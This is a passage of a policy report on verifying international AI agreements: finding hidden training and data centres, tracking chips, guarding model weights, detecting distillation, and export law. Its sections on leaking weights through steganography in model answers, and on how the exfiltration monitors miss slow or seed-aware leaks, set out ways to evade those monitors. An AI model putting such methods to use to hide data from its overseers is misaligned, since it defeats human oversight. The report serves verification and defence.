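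If the ten companies use ten different providers, no provider sees the total. The slower connections between data centres would hamper the training but might not prevent it. The verifier would need records from all the providers, and each provider would have to recognise training on its own machines. Otherwise, the records of companies training a model would look the same as those of companies only using one to answer questions.

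Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a provider can detect training without reading the customer's code or data. Their program used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use, taken once a second. Across nine types of chip, it told training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other work, so a provider with 10,000 non-training jobs would have about 300 to investigate. When they disguised training in ways new to the program, it caught at least 90 per cent in 15 of 20 families of disguise, but only about 43 per cent in the hardest case.

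These readings are more trustworthy in the rental tier than in Johor, because a customer who rents a chip controls only its own programs, while a chip's owner could make the software report false values. Rahman and Tajdari assume that owned chips have special hardware to prevent this, but that hardware is not yet available.

### When inspection reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to reassure the other side, but not enough to help it attack or overtake the inspected country, and that these two demands often conflict. When no level of monitoring meets both, the two sides keep arming even if both would prefer a deal. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where the government had reason to fear that weapons inspections would also expose it to its enemies.

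This argument applies strongly to data centres. An inspector who can read everything on the Johor chips could confirm compliance, but could also copy the country's best model, its companies' data and its army's queries. Even knowing the floor plan and power supply would help a saboteur. The country with the better technology has more to lose from inspections and the other has more to learn, so they will rarely agree on how much inspectors should see.

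The instruments could also expose the models running on the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights. Their own program did almost as well with about 40,000 readings of the current a second as with 10 million. An agreement could reduce the risk by limiting sensors to the lower rate, which should give a spy much less information.

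A more ambitious remedy is to have a machine check the secret information and report only the result to the inspectors. Shavit's trusted computer would have no outside connection. The recipient would load its transcripts onto it, and the inspectors would learn only whether the checks had succeeded. Lawfare points out that human inspectors remember what they have seen, whereas both sides can examine a program line by line to make sure it keeps nothing. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of mutually inspected code. It was a useful trial, but the participants were not rivals, and none of them was likely to attack the machine.

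Rivals would also have to agree on whose chips go into the trusted computer. China would suspect a hidden flaw in Nvidia's chips, and the United States would suspect one in Huawei's. The June 2026 working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that different machines repeat the same calculation and check one another, so that neither side has to trust any particular chip. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same idea to their network tap. A simple optical splitter sends the recipient a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the recipient can confirm that it contains only hashes. Nobody has tested either design against a hostile government.

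Nuclear history gives some reason for caution. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to develop instruments to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing anything about the warhead's design. They built prototypes, but governments never used them for real inspections. Kimpson mentions a related difficulty that also affects his power monitor. A machine can compare a warhead with a reference warhead and report only whether they match, but someone still has to make sure that the reference is genuine. However, American and Chinese researchers are already working on AI verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could widen the range of risks on which Washington and Beijing can cooperate.

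To protect some secrets, the agreement could let the recipient keep a small number of chips for its army or intelligence service in a room that inspectors never enter. If the room held 500 H100s running at 40 per cent of top speed, they would need about 19 months to perform 10^25 operations, so they could not quickly break the training limit. The inspectors would seal the room's network connection and measure its total power use to estimate roughly how many chips were running there. The recipient could still use those chips to run a dangerous model or train smaller ones, and the supplier would have to decide before signing whether to accept that risk.

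## Can undeclared compute be found?

Inspectors know where the exempt room is and roughly how many chips it holds. If the recipient is training a forbidden model in a third, undeclared building, inspectors don't know that building's location or chip count, and clean reports from Johor would even make the supplier less suspicious.

The third building would not need to be very big. At 40 per cent of top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^25 operations in 30 days, which equals the training limit in the invented agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit one-tenth as high, the strictest limit in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

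### Monitored, new and hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an agreement has to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site, and find existing chips that nobody monitors. The eight proposals contain 15 kinds of policy for monitored chips, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden ones. Two of the eight proposals include no method for finding hidden chips, although both would ban training runs above a fixed size.

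Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations take less computing power. It gets much harder because small sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more ordinary buildings to check. Monitoring stays feasible because inspectors watch each chip and can, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole building. Tracking new chips also stays feasible because inspectors can follow each one from the factory, however few a violator needs.

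### Known owners, unknown buildings

Their figures come from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch found the buildings for only 15 per cent of the world total, about 3 million chips. The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's world total as 20 million of those.

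Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace most of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is too high to be reassuring, because a million H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours.

The bound is also less reliable than it looks. Epoch AI divided total sales among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It did not track individual chips or record which country they are in. If a company with a million chips moved 10,000 of them to a secret site, Epoch's figure for that company would not change.

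Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government that looked for all of them would find more. But Epoch finds sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, and a well-hidden site does not appear in the news. Epoch acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

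### What satellites and power records reveal

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and satellites can photograph the equipment that removes it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW but fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Such a site usually has tall cooling towers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning and nothing distinctive on the outside.

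The paper concludes that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW and may fail below that. The evidence is thin and comes from one program, which Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres. In its test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the test provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, since a program that finds a third of them would miss four in a row about one time in five. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might reveal smaller sites.

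Searching a country for data centres is harder than recognising one in a picture. If an image-recognition program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors in a country with a million candidate buildings would have to visit about 1,000 that were not data centres.

The table shows how quickly sites of different sizes could break a training limit at 40 per cent of top speed.

| H100s | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
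|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | Large cooling plant, substation, power lines | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 8 years |

One smuggler's order can include enough chips for a site in the dangerous part of this range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, mentions a reported order of 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. Installed together, the chips would draw about 2.4 MW, less than the largest site that Clymer's program missed, and could perform 10^24 operations in 12 days.

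Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it draws nearly the same power day and night. A steady load of 10 MW is noticeable, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too. Millions of American businesses use about 0.1 MW, so a steady load of that size doesn't help identify a data centre. The utility also has to cooperate, and an owner can bypass it by generating power on site.

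The records are most useful alongside satellite images. If the records show that a plain warehouse uses 10 MW around the clock, it is worth inspecting, even if the images show no cooling towers. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

### Deliberate concealment

The 10 MW limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They admit that researchers know little about how effective concealment can be.

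*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half-hour. Technicians cannot get into a sealed capsule to replug a cable, so the owner would need many spare chips and connections.

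Heat sensors would be unlikely to find an underwater cluster once it was running, except in calm, shallow water. Its construction would be easier to notice, partly because only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as a factory. Seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling machinery, but someone has to place them near the site, so they are only useful for checking places that are already under suspicion.

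### Why smaller sites become dangerous

Finding every site above 10 MW is enough only while a serious violation requires that much power. Better algorithms reduce the power needed. If the compute required for a certain dangerous ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 10^24 in two years, and about 1,100 H100s could then train it in a month. Negotiators could lower the training limit, but inspectors would then have to find sites that are hard to tell apart from hospitals. Newer chips also reduce the power needed, since about 4,400 of Nvidia's B200s do the work of 10,000 H100s with less electricity.

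A cheat can also split a training run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that clusters of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Each cluster would draw about 5 MW, half the power draw at which satellites are known to detect sites reliably.

Splitting a training run across several sites slows it, and an intelligence agency might notice the traffic between them. More sites also create more chances of discovery. If each of ten sites had an independent 10 per cent chance of being found, inspectors would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would be enough to prove a violation. Even so, Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than hunting for secret data centres.

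### Accounting from the factory

Tracking is easiest if it starts when a chip is made. Suppose a packaging plant finishes 100,000 chips in three months. Inspectors have seen 80,000 of them installed at monitored sites and 17,000 in sealed warehouses, and have watched the destruction of 1,000 faulty ones. The other 2,000 are missing, but the inspectors know their identity numbers and who last held them, so they can start by questioning those holders.

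Inspectors can also check the number of chips a plant reports against its deliveries of high-bandwidth memory. If each chip needs five stacks of memory, 100,000 chips need 500,000 stacks. Deliveries of 550,000 would suggest that the plant had made 10,000 undeclared chips or was storing the extra memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten think this kind of tracking would be enough today, because so few factories can make the chips and their components. A coalition that controlled those factories could stop production at any plant it could not monitor. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now. Such a factory might become possible as the chips needed for a violation become simpler, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

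Inspectors have no complete list of the chips already sold. Owners have resold some, and some of the shell companies that bought them no longer exist. An old chip that nobody recorded doesn't leave a gap in the accounts the way a missing new chip does, so inspectors can never be sure they have found them all. A scheme that covers only new chips avoids this problem, and if it works, inspectors have to succeed in finding the old chips only once.

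Old chips also become a smaller share of the world's computing power. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the world's stock doubled every year, today's chips would make up an eighth of it in three years, or less if many broke down. Their shrinking share eases the worry that a cheat will overtake everyone else, but it does little to protect a fixed training limit, which old H100s can still break however many new chips there are. A supplier that starts with new chips therefore has to accept a gap that closes only as the old ones wear out.

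### Rounding up the old chips

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest would take two years. Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they can break the limit fastest, are the easiest to find and hold most of the chips.

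To find undeclared chips, governments would demand declarations and compare them with several years of sales records from chipmakers and server companies. They could buy chips from owners or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips to a monitored site. They would also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them in secret. The ten-day target looks optimistic because it depends on using records and interviews to find sites that may be too small for satellites to help much.

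The methods also depend on an honest government. If it is hiding the chips itself, other countries need sources it does not control, and people who work on the project are among the best. Informers are also less likely to reveal small sites, because fewer people know about them. In the earlier example, if ten people knew the secret instead of 50, the chance of exposure would fall from 64 to 18 per cent.

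Rewards could improve those odds. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, which makes a 10,000-chip site worth more than $300 million. A reward of 1 per cent of that, about $3 million, might persuade an engineer to talk, provided the offer included a safe way out for the engineer's family.

Intelligence agencies can start by looking for the people who might work on a secret AI project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests identifying the organisations and researchers most likely to join one, then checking financial records for unusual hiring and chip rentals. Agents could also pose as recruiters for a secret project. Even so, the paper says AI research will probably be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace, and research needs relatively few chips. The Institute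 for Progress, an American think tank, wants US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's AI compute without that country's help.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes the estimate under the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The range is an 80 per cent interval, and the group says it remains very uncertain about the subject. The estimated share of today's 20 million H100-equivalents would be 20,000 to 280,000, well above the size that satellites can find when nobody hides the site. Because the estimate assumes that diversion starts a year before a deal, it implies that governments should collect sales records before they start to negotiate.

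### Chips made in China

Factory accounting requires access to the factories, and China has a growing number that no American supplier can inspect. ChinaTalk estimated in 2026 that Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounted for about 700,000 of these H100-equivalents, from some 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. It has made both since early 2024, so its average output was very roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents a year. These figures use the chips' advertised speeds, which ChinaTalk doubts they always reach.

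That range spans 540,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 50 sites of 10,000 each. Outside estimates can therefore help judge China's overall strength, but they cannot rule out hidden sites.

Output is likely to grow. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought its next training chip forward by nine months, although it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to gain most from the shift away from Nvidia and AMD.

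Inspectors could check these numbers against memory deliveries, as in the packaging example, but Downing reports that Huawei ships its own high-bandwidth memory without naming a source. Inspectors who do not know who makes the memory cannot compare deliveries with finished chips.

The invented agreement requires the recipient to declare every AI chip in the country, including Chinese ones. For now, Huawei's shortage at home probably leaves it few chips to sell abroad. Once it has more, the American supplier would need Huawei's records as well as its own to verify the declaration. If China itself joined an agreement, foreign inspectors would have to work inside its chip factories, though China built its chip industry largely to escape foreign control. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production.

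## Can the transfer of a model be verified?

Unlike a hidden data centre, a stolen model doesn't occupy a building, draw power or give off heat until someone runs it. In the model tier of the invented agreement, the recipient may keep one of the supplier's advanced models in two listed data centres, on condition that no copy leaves. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so there is no empty slot in the rack as there would be after the theft of a chip. The copy also has no physical mass to move across a border, no customs record and no fixed location.

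Copying is also quick. The one-terabyte file of a model with a trillion parameters (weights) contains 8 × 10^12 bits. A link of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre, can send it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Inspectors who checked the network at one random moment every hour would have roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing the transfer.

Inspectors have to catch the copying as it happens or recognise the copy when someone uses it. Their chances depend heavily on how the supplier shared the model.

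### Four ways to share a model

| Form of sharing | What the supplier can see | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through the supplier's servers | Every request and answer, and the account behind it | Who uses the model, how much and for what | All further use, but not answers already given |
| Weights sealed in a monitored data centre abroad | What seals, cameras and network instruments record | Outgoing data and the number of chips | Further use, if the chips need a key that the supplier renews |
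| Weights handed over | What the recipient reports | Only what the recipient agrees to | Updates and later models |
| Weights published | Little beyond the number of downloads | Almost nothing | Nothing |

A supplier that runs a model itself can restrict who uses it. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI offered European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model reserved for vetted defenders, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*.

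Sealed weights are a compromise for recipients that want the model in their own territory. The file arrives encrypted, and the chips can decrypt it only with a key that the supplier controls. This resembles Petrie's offline licensing and has the same weakness, which is that the recipient owns the building and has plenty of time to attack the hardware. The model tier could use either sealed weights or a plain file. With a plain file, most of the technical checks below stop working as soon as the recipient moves the file to an unmonitored computer.

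### Auditing the sites

An auditor can examine who may log in to the machines that hold the weights, whether staff can attach a drive, and how quickly anyone would notice a break-in. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes five security levels for such sites. Level 1 probably stops amateurs. Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, level 4 most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 most of those powers' top-priority operations. An agreement could specify a level for each listed site.

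The supplier's own sites need audits too. A copy on the black market could have come from either the supplier or the recipient, and a recipient with good security could be blamed for a theft from the supplier. In his April 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn of CSET said that AI developers are often young companies with little experience of serious espionage. He argued that a restricted model such as Mythos is an especially attractive target, because a government that wants to know what the model can do has to steal it.

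Lohn recommends mandatory security standards, or at least a duty to report breaches. He considers the existing laws in California and New York too general. A federal rule could apply only to companies with large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue, which can afford the cost. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the Diffusion Rule would have imposed strict security conditions on storing the most advanced American model weights abroad. That rule is gone, so an access agreement would have to set its own security conditions.

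An audit shows how difficult a theft would be, but not whether one has happened. It is also useful only if the people who run the site want to prevent theft. If the recipient's government orders them to copy the model, the site's security will not protect the supplier.

### Limiting outgoing data

A cap on outgoing data does not depend on the staff's loyalty, provided the supplier or a neutral inspectorate controls the device that enforces it. Suppose the data centre in Johor sends its users 10 million answers a day, each about three kilobytes of text, for a total of 30 gigabytes. If the device lets out at most 33 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs about 333 days to send one terabyte, instead of 13 minutes. The thief could go faster by replacing some of the answers with pieces of the model, but users would soon complain.

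Slowing a leak is useful because models lose value as they age. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may be worthless by the time the thief has all of it. A cap can slow a leak from the first kind to the third.

A cap on outgoing data works best for a model that produces only text. If the recipient also uses the model to make videos, the cap has to be far higher, and a terabyte may leave in a day. The cap does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the site still needs cameras, searches and sealed cabinets. The cap must apply from the day the weights arrive, because it cannot reveal a copy that left earlier.

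### Finding weights hidden in answers

A thief can also hide the weights inside normal answers. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. Someone who has taken over the server could use some of these choices to encode data, and the text would still read normally. Hiding one message inside another is called steganography.

Rinberg and colleagues look for model weights hidden in a server's responses by recomputing those responses with the same random seed. Where a token differs from the one the server sent, their program calculates how likely the chips' rounding is to have caused the difference, and flags the token if rounding is a very unlikely cause. Inspectors could use a similar method to check whether the recipient is running the declared model.

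The check was tested on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one of the largest, it reduced the information a thief could get out unnoticed to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. For a one-terabyte model on a server that sends out about a terabyte a day, that would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when monitoring is continuous. If one harmless token in 10,000 triggers an alarm, 250 answers of 300 tokens each will produce seven or eight. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token in its most suspicious category. It raised false alarms on nearly every harmless series of 250 answers and completely missed one of their attacks. The comparison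 is a little harsh, since the original method did not specify how to combine evidence over time, but anyone who deployed it would have had to choose some rule.

Their own test adds up weak evidence across answers. Its chance of raising a false alarm stays at or below 1 per cent, however long it runs. On four models, it caught the simpler attack every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who also knew the seed could leak more slowly, and the test caught this on only some models. The 1 per cent guarantee holds only while the software and the mix of requests stay as they were during calibration, so the test may need recalibrating after an update.

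The leaks that escaped detection carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, sending a one-terabyte model takes about 2.7 × 10^14 tokens. If Johor's 10 million daily answers average 700 tokens, that would take about a century. A provider with a trillion tokens of traffic a day could leak the same model in about nine months, so the check protects a small site better than a very busy one. A password or an encryption key is only a few hundred bits long and could leak from either. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that such checks can limit the channel but "cannot remove it", because a server has to answer its users.

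Someone also has to repeat the requests. The supplier could do it, since it has the weights, but the recipient will not want the supplier to read questions from its ministries and hospitals. The trusted computer that Shavit proposed for checking training records could also repeat the requests, as long as both sides accept it.

### Recognising a copy or a descendant

If a copy does get out, the supplier may be able to recognise it by its behaviour. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that builds a fingerprint from the original model's internal scores and compares it with the text that a suspect model returns. The tester needs full access to the original but only has to send questions to the suspect. The test assumes that the suspect's owner has not changed the model or its interface to evade detection, but a government that had broken an agreement would have a strong reason to make such changes.

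Error rates vary between methods. In a comparison in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), one method recognised about 89 per cent of related models and had trouble distinguishing weak similarities due to shared origin from coincidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that methods that compare only the outputs of two models are not always reliable.

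A distilled model is harder to recognize because it never contained the original model's weights. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the suspect model, or "student", with an earlier version of itself, measuring how well each version predicts the answers of several possible "teachers". If the newer version has become much better at predicting one teacher's answers in particular, it probably trained on them.

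When the researchers knew that one of the candidates was the teacher, the method identified it correctly for all 19 students they had distilled themselves and for seven public models known to descend from DeepSeek's R1. It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the teacher. After calibration on other students of R1, the method was right in 26 of 28 such tests on the public models, or 92.9 per cent. In laboratory tests with a teacher not used in the calibration, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

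The method also failed completely when it had only R1's final answers, without the reasoning behind them. Developers of closed models often show only a summary of the reasoning. This will hamper outside auditors more than the supplier, which has its own records.

Chen and Du (2026) report a better result in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*. Their test caught every distilled model at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but the study was small and used one teacher model. At that accuracy, if 10 of 1,000 models on the market were illegitimately distilled, the test would flag those 10 and about 20 legitimate ones. A positive result should therefore open an investigation, like the alarms in the penalty ladder.

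A supplier can improve its chances by preparing the model in advance. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output, such as a slight preference for certain words. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a watermark built into a model's weights carried over to a student model trained on 40,000 of its texts, although the false alarm rate was slightly above the 1 per cent target. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), rewording a model's written reasoning before customers saw it made the text less useful for training and planted a watermark in any student trained on it, with almost no false alarms.

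*Watermark Basins* (2026) finds that its test for a watermark weakens if the distiller rewrites the teacher's reasoning before using it or trains the student further, or if the student is questioned about a different subject. Still, a supplier that gave each recipient a copy with its own watermark might learn whose copy had leaked, which would make passing on a model riskier.

All these tests require querying the suspect model, which a supplier can't do if an army runs a stolen copy on a closed network.

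### Screening the customers

When the model stays on the supplier's servers, the supplier mainly needs to verify who is using it. Identity checks work reasonably well for a few thousand named officials but poorly for a service open to the public. When the US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

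Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a thriving grey market for it there. Resellers get past location blocks, payment checks and identity checks, and sell access for as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official price. Most of their customers are ordinary users, including students, professors and programmers, whose spending funds a system that distillers can also use. Uren expects the sellers to adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban.

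In the rental tier, the recipient promises to name every user. The supplier can check the names against the accounts, but a named user may be asking questions on behalf of someone else.

### Distillation through the front door

Distilling a model requires many of its answers, but not its weights or a break-in. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models with "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026).

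The campaigns grew, and Uren reports that Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary busy user might have, so a limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign.

In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. However, they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and both models came out later. The general charge does not depend on this detail,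 but sanctions based on the advisory would need a more exact record.

It is also unclear how much of Chinese models' progress is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers also credited engineering, algorithms and data. The Reuters report, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), draws on more than 300 Chinese documents. It concludes that distillation can transfer selected skills cheaply, but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

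One of those documents describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model further. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If each example had 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the training limit in the invented agreement. Even training on ten billion tokens would take less than a two-thousandth of the limit. Instruments designed to detect large training runs would therefore register nothing unusual in the amount of computing, even if their readings showed that it was training.

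### How suppliers detect distillation

Detection relies on patterns across many accounts, because a single prompt rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill, and for accounts that share payment methods or act at the same time. It then uses technical records to link the accounts to a company. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

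NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately, and comparing records between developers, cloud companies and resellers. Comparing records helps because distillers spread their questions over several providers. The agencies also suggest subtly worsening the answers given to suspected distillers, which could spoil their training data. But a wrongly suspected customer would get bad answers without knowing it, which could be dangerous if the customer is a hospital. An access agreement should at least require the supplier to warn a recipient before worsening its answers.

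Distillation is much harder to detect from the records when the distiller buys other people's conversations. Uren describes resellers that keep their customers' questions and the model's answers and sell them to Chinese developers. The questions come from thousands of real users with ordinary needs, so there is no campaign of questioning to detect. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) also considers these purchases much harder to stop than direct questioning.

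The model tier is even worse for the supplier, because a recipient that runs the weights in its own building can generate as many answers as it likes and the supplier has no account records. A monitor at the data centre could record how many tokens the model produces but could not easily detect whether someone later used them for training.

American law offers little help against distillation so far. The developers' terms of use restrict it, but Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether the laws on computer misuse, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Chinese regulators told American officials in July that distillation was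 a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm promise, AsiaOne reports. Washington has also hesitated to use the penalties it already has. Uren cites a Reuters report that Washington dropped a plan to blacklist more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

### What export law can do about published weights

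Once a developer publishes a model's weights, both the developer and its government lose control of them. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is before publication, when only one company has the weights. After that, a government can regulate the companies that host or run the model, or the chips it runs on, but each step reaches fewer of the people who have a copy.

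The 2025 control on model weights counted any later fine-tuning towards its limit, but it exempted weights that were already "published", as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. That word has a narrow meaning in American export law. Microsoft told the government in 2024 that a model had to be freely available "without limitation on distribution" to qualify, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* (2024). The control might therefore still have covered a model that anyone could download under a restrictive licence.

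The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is freely available, but it meant that any strong open release, including a Chinese one, could have removed the licence requirement for some American closed models.

Since the government withdrew the control, American developers no longer face a general licence requirement for transferring closed weights to a foreign customer. The government can still intervene in particular cases, as it did in June with a letter to one company. An access agreement therefore cannot rely on a general export rule to prohibit passing on a model. The supplier would have to write that duty into the agreement or the licence for the chips, as the H200 rule does for models trained on rented chips.

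A new control would face legal and political resistance. It is unclear whether American courts would treat weights as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. The technology industry campaigned in 2026 against restrictions on Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. That could include testing models before release, when developers can still withhold the weights.

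### Which promises to put in the agreement

| Promise | Best evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Only named users will use the hosted model | Account records and identity checks | Whether a user is acting for someone else |
| Sealed weights will stay in the listed data centre | Seals, a cap on outgoing data and repeated requests | Whether a very slow leak is under way |
| The recipient will not pass on weights it was given | Origin tests and watermarks, if a copy appears | Whether anyone uses a copy in secret |
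| The recipient will not train other models on the outputs | Usage patterns and tests of its new models | Whether it bought or generated answers unseen |
| The recipient will not publish the weights | The publication itself | Almost nothing, but nobody can undo it |

Inspectors can verify the first two promises fairly well, because outside access to the weights still goes through the supplier or its instruments. A breach of the ban on publishing is easy to detect but can't be undone. For the other two promises, finding no violations is weak evidence of compliance, so the supplier has to rely on the threat of serious consequences.

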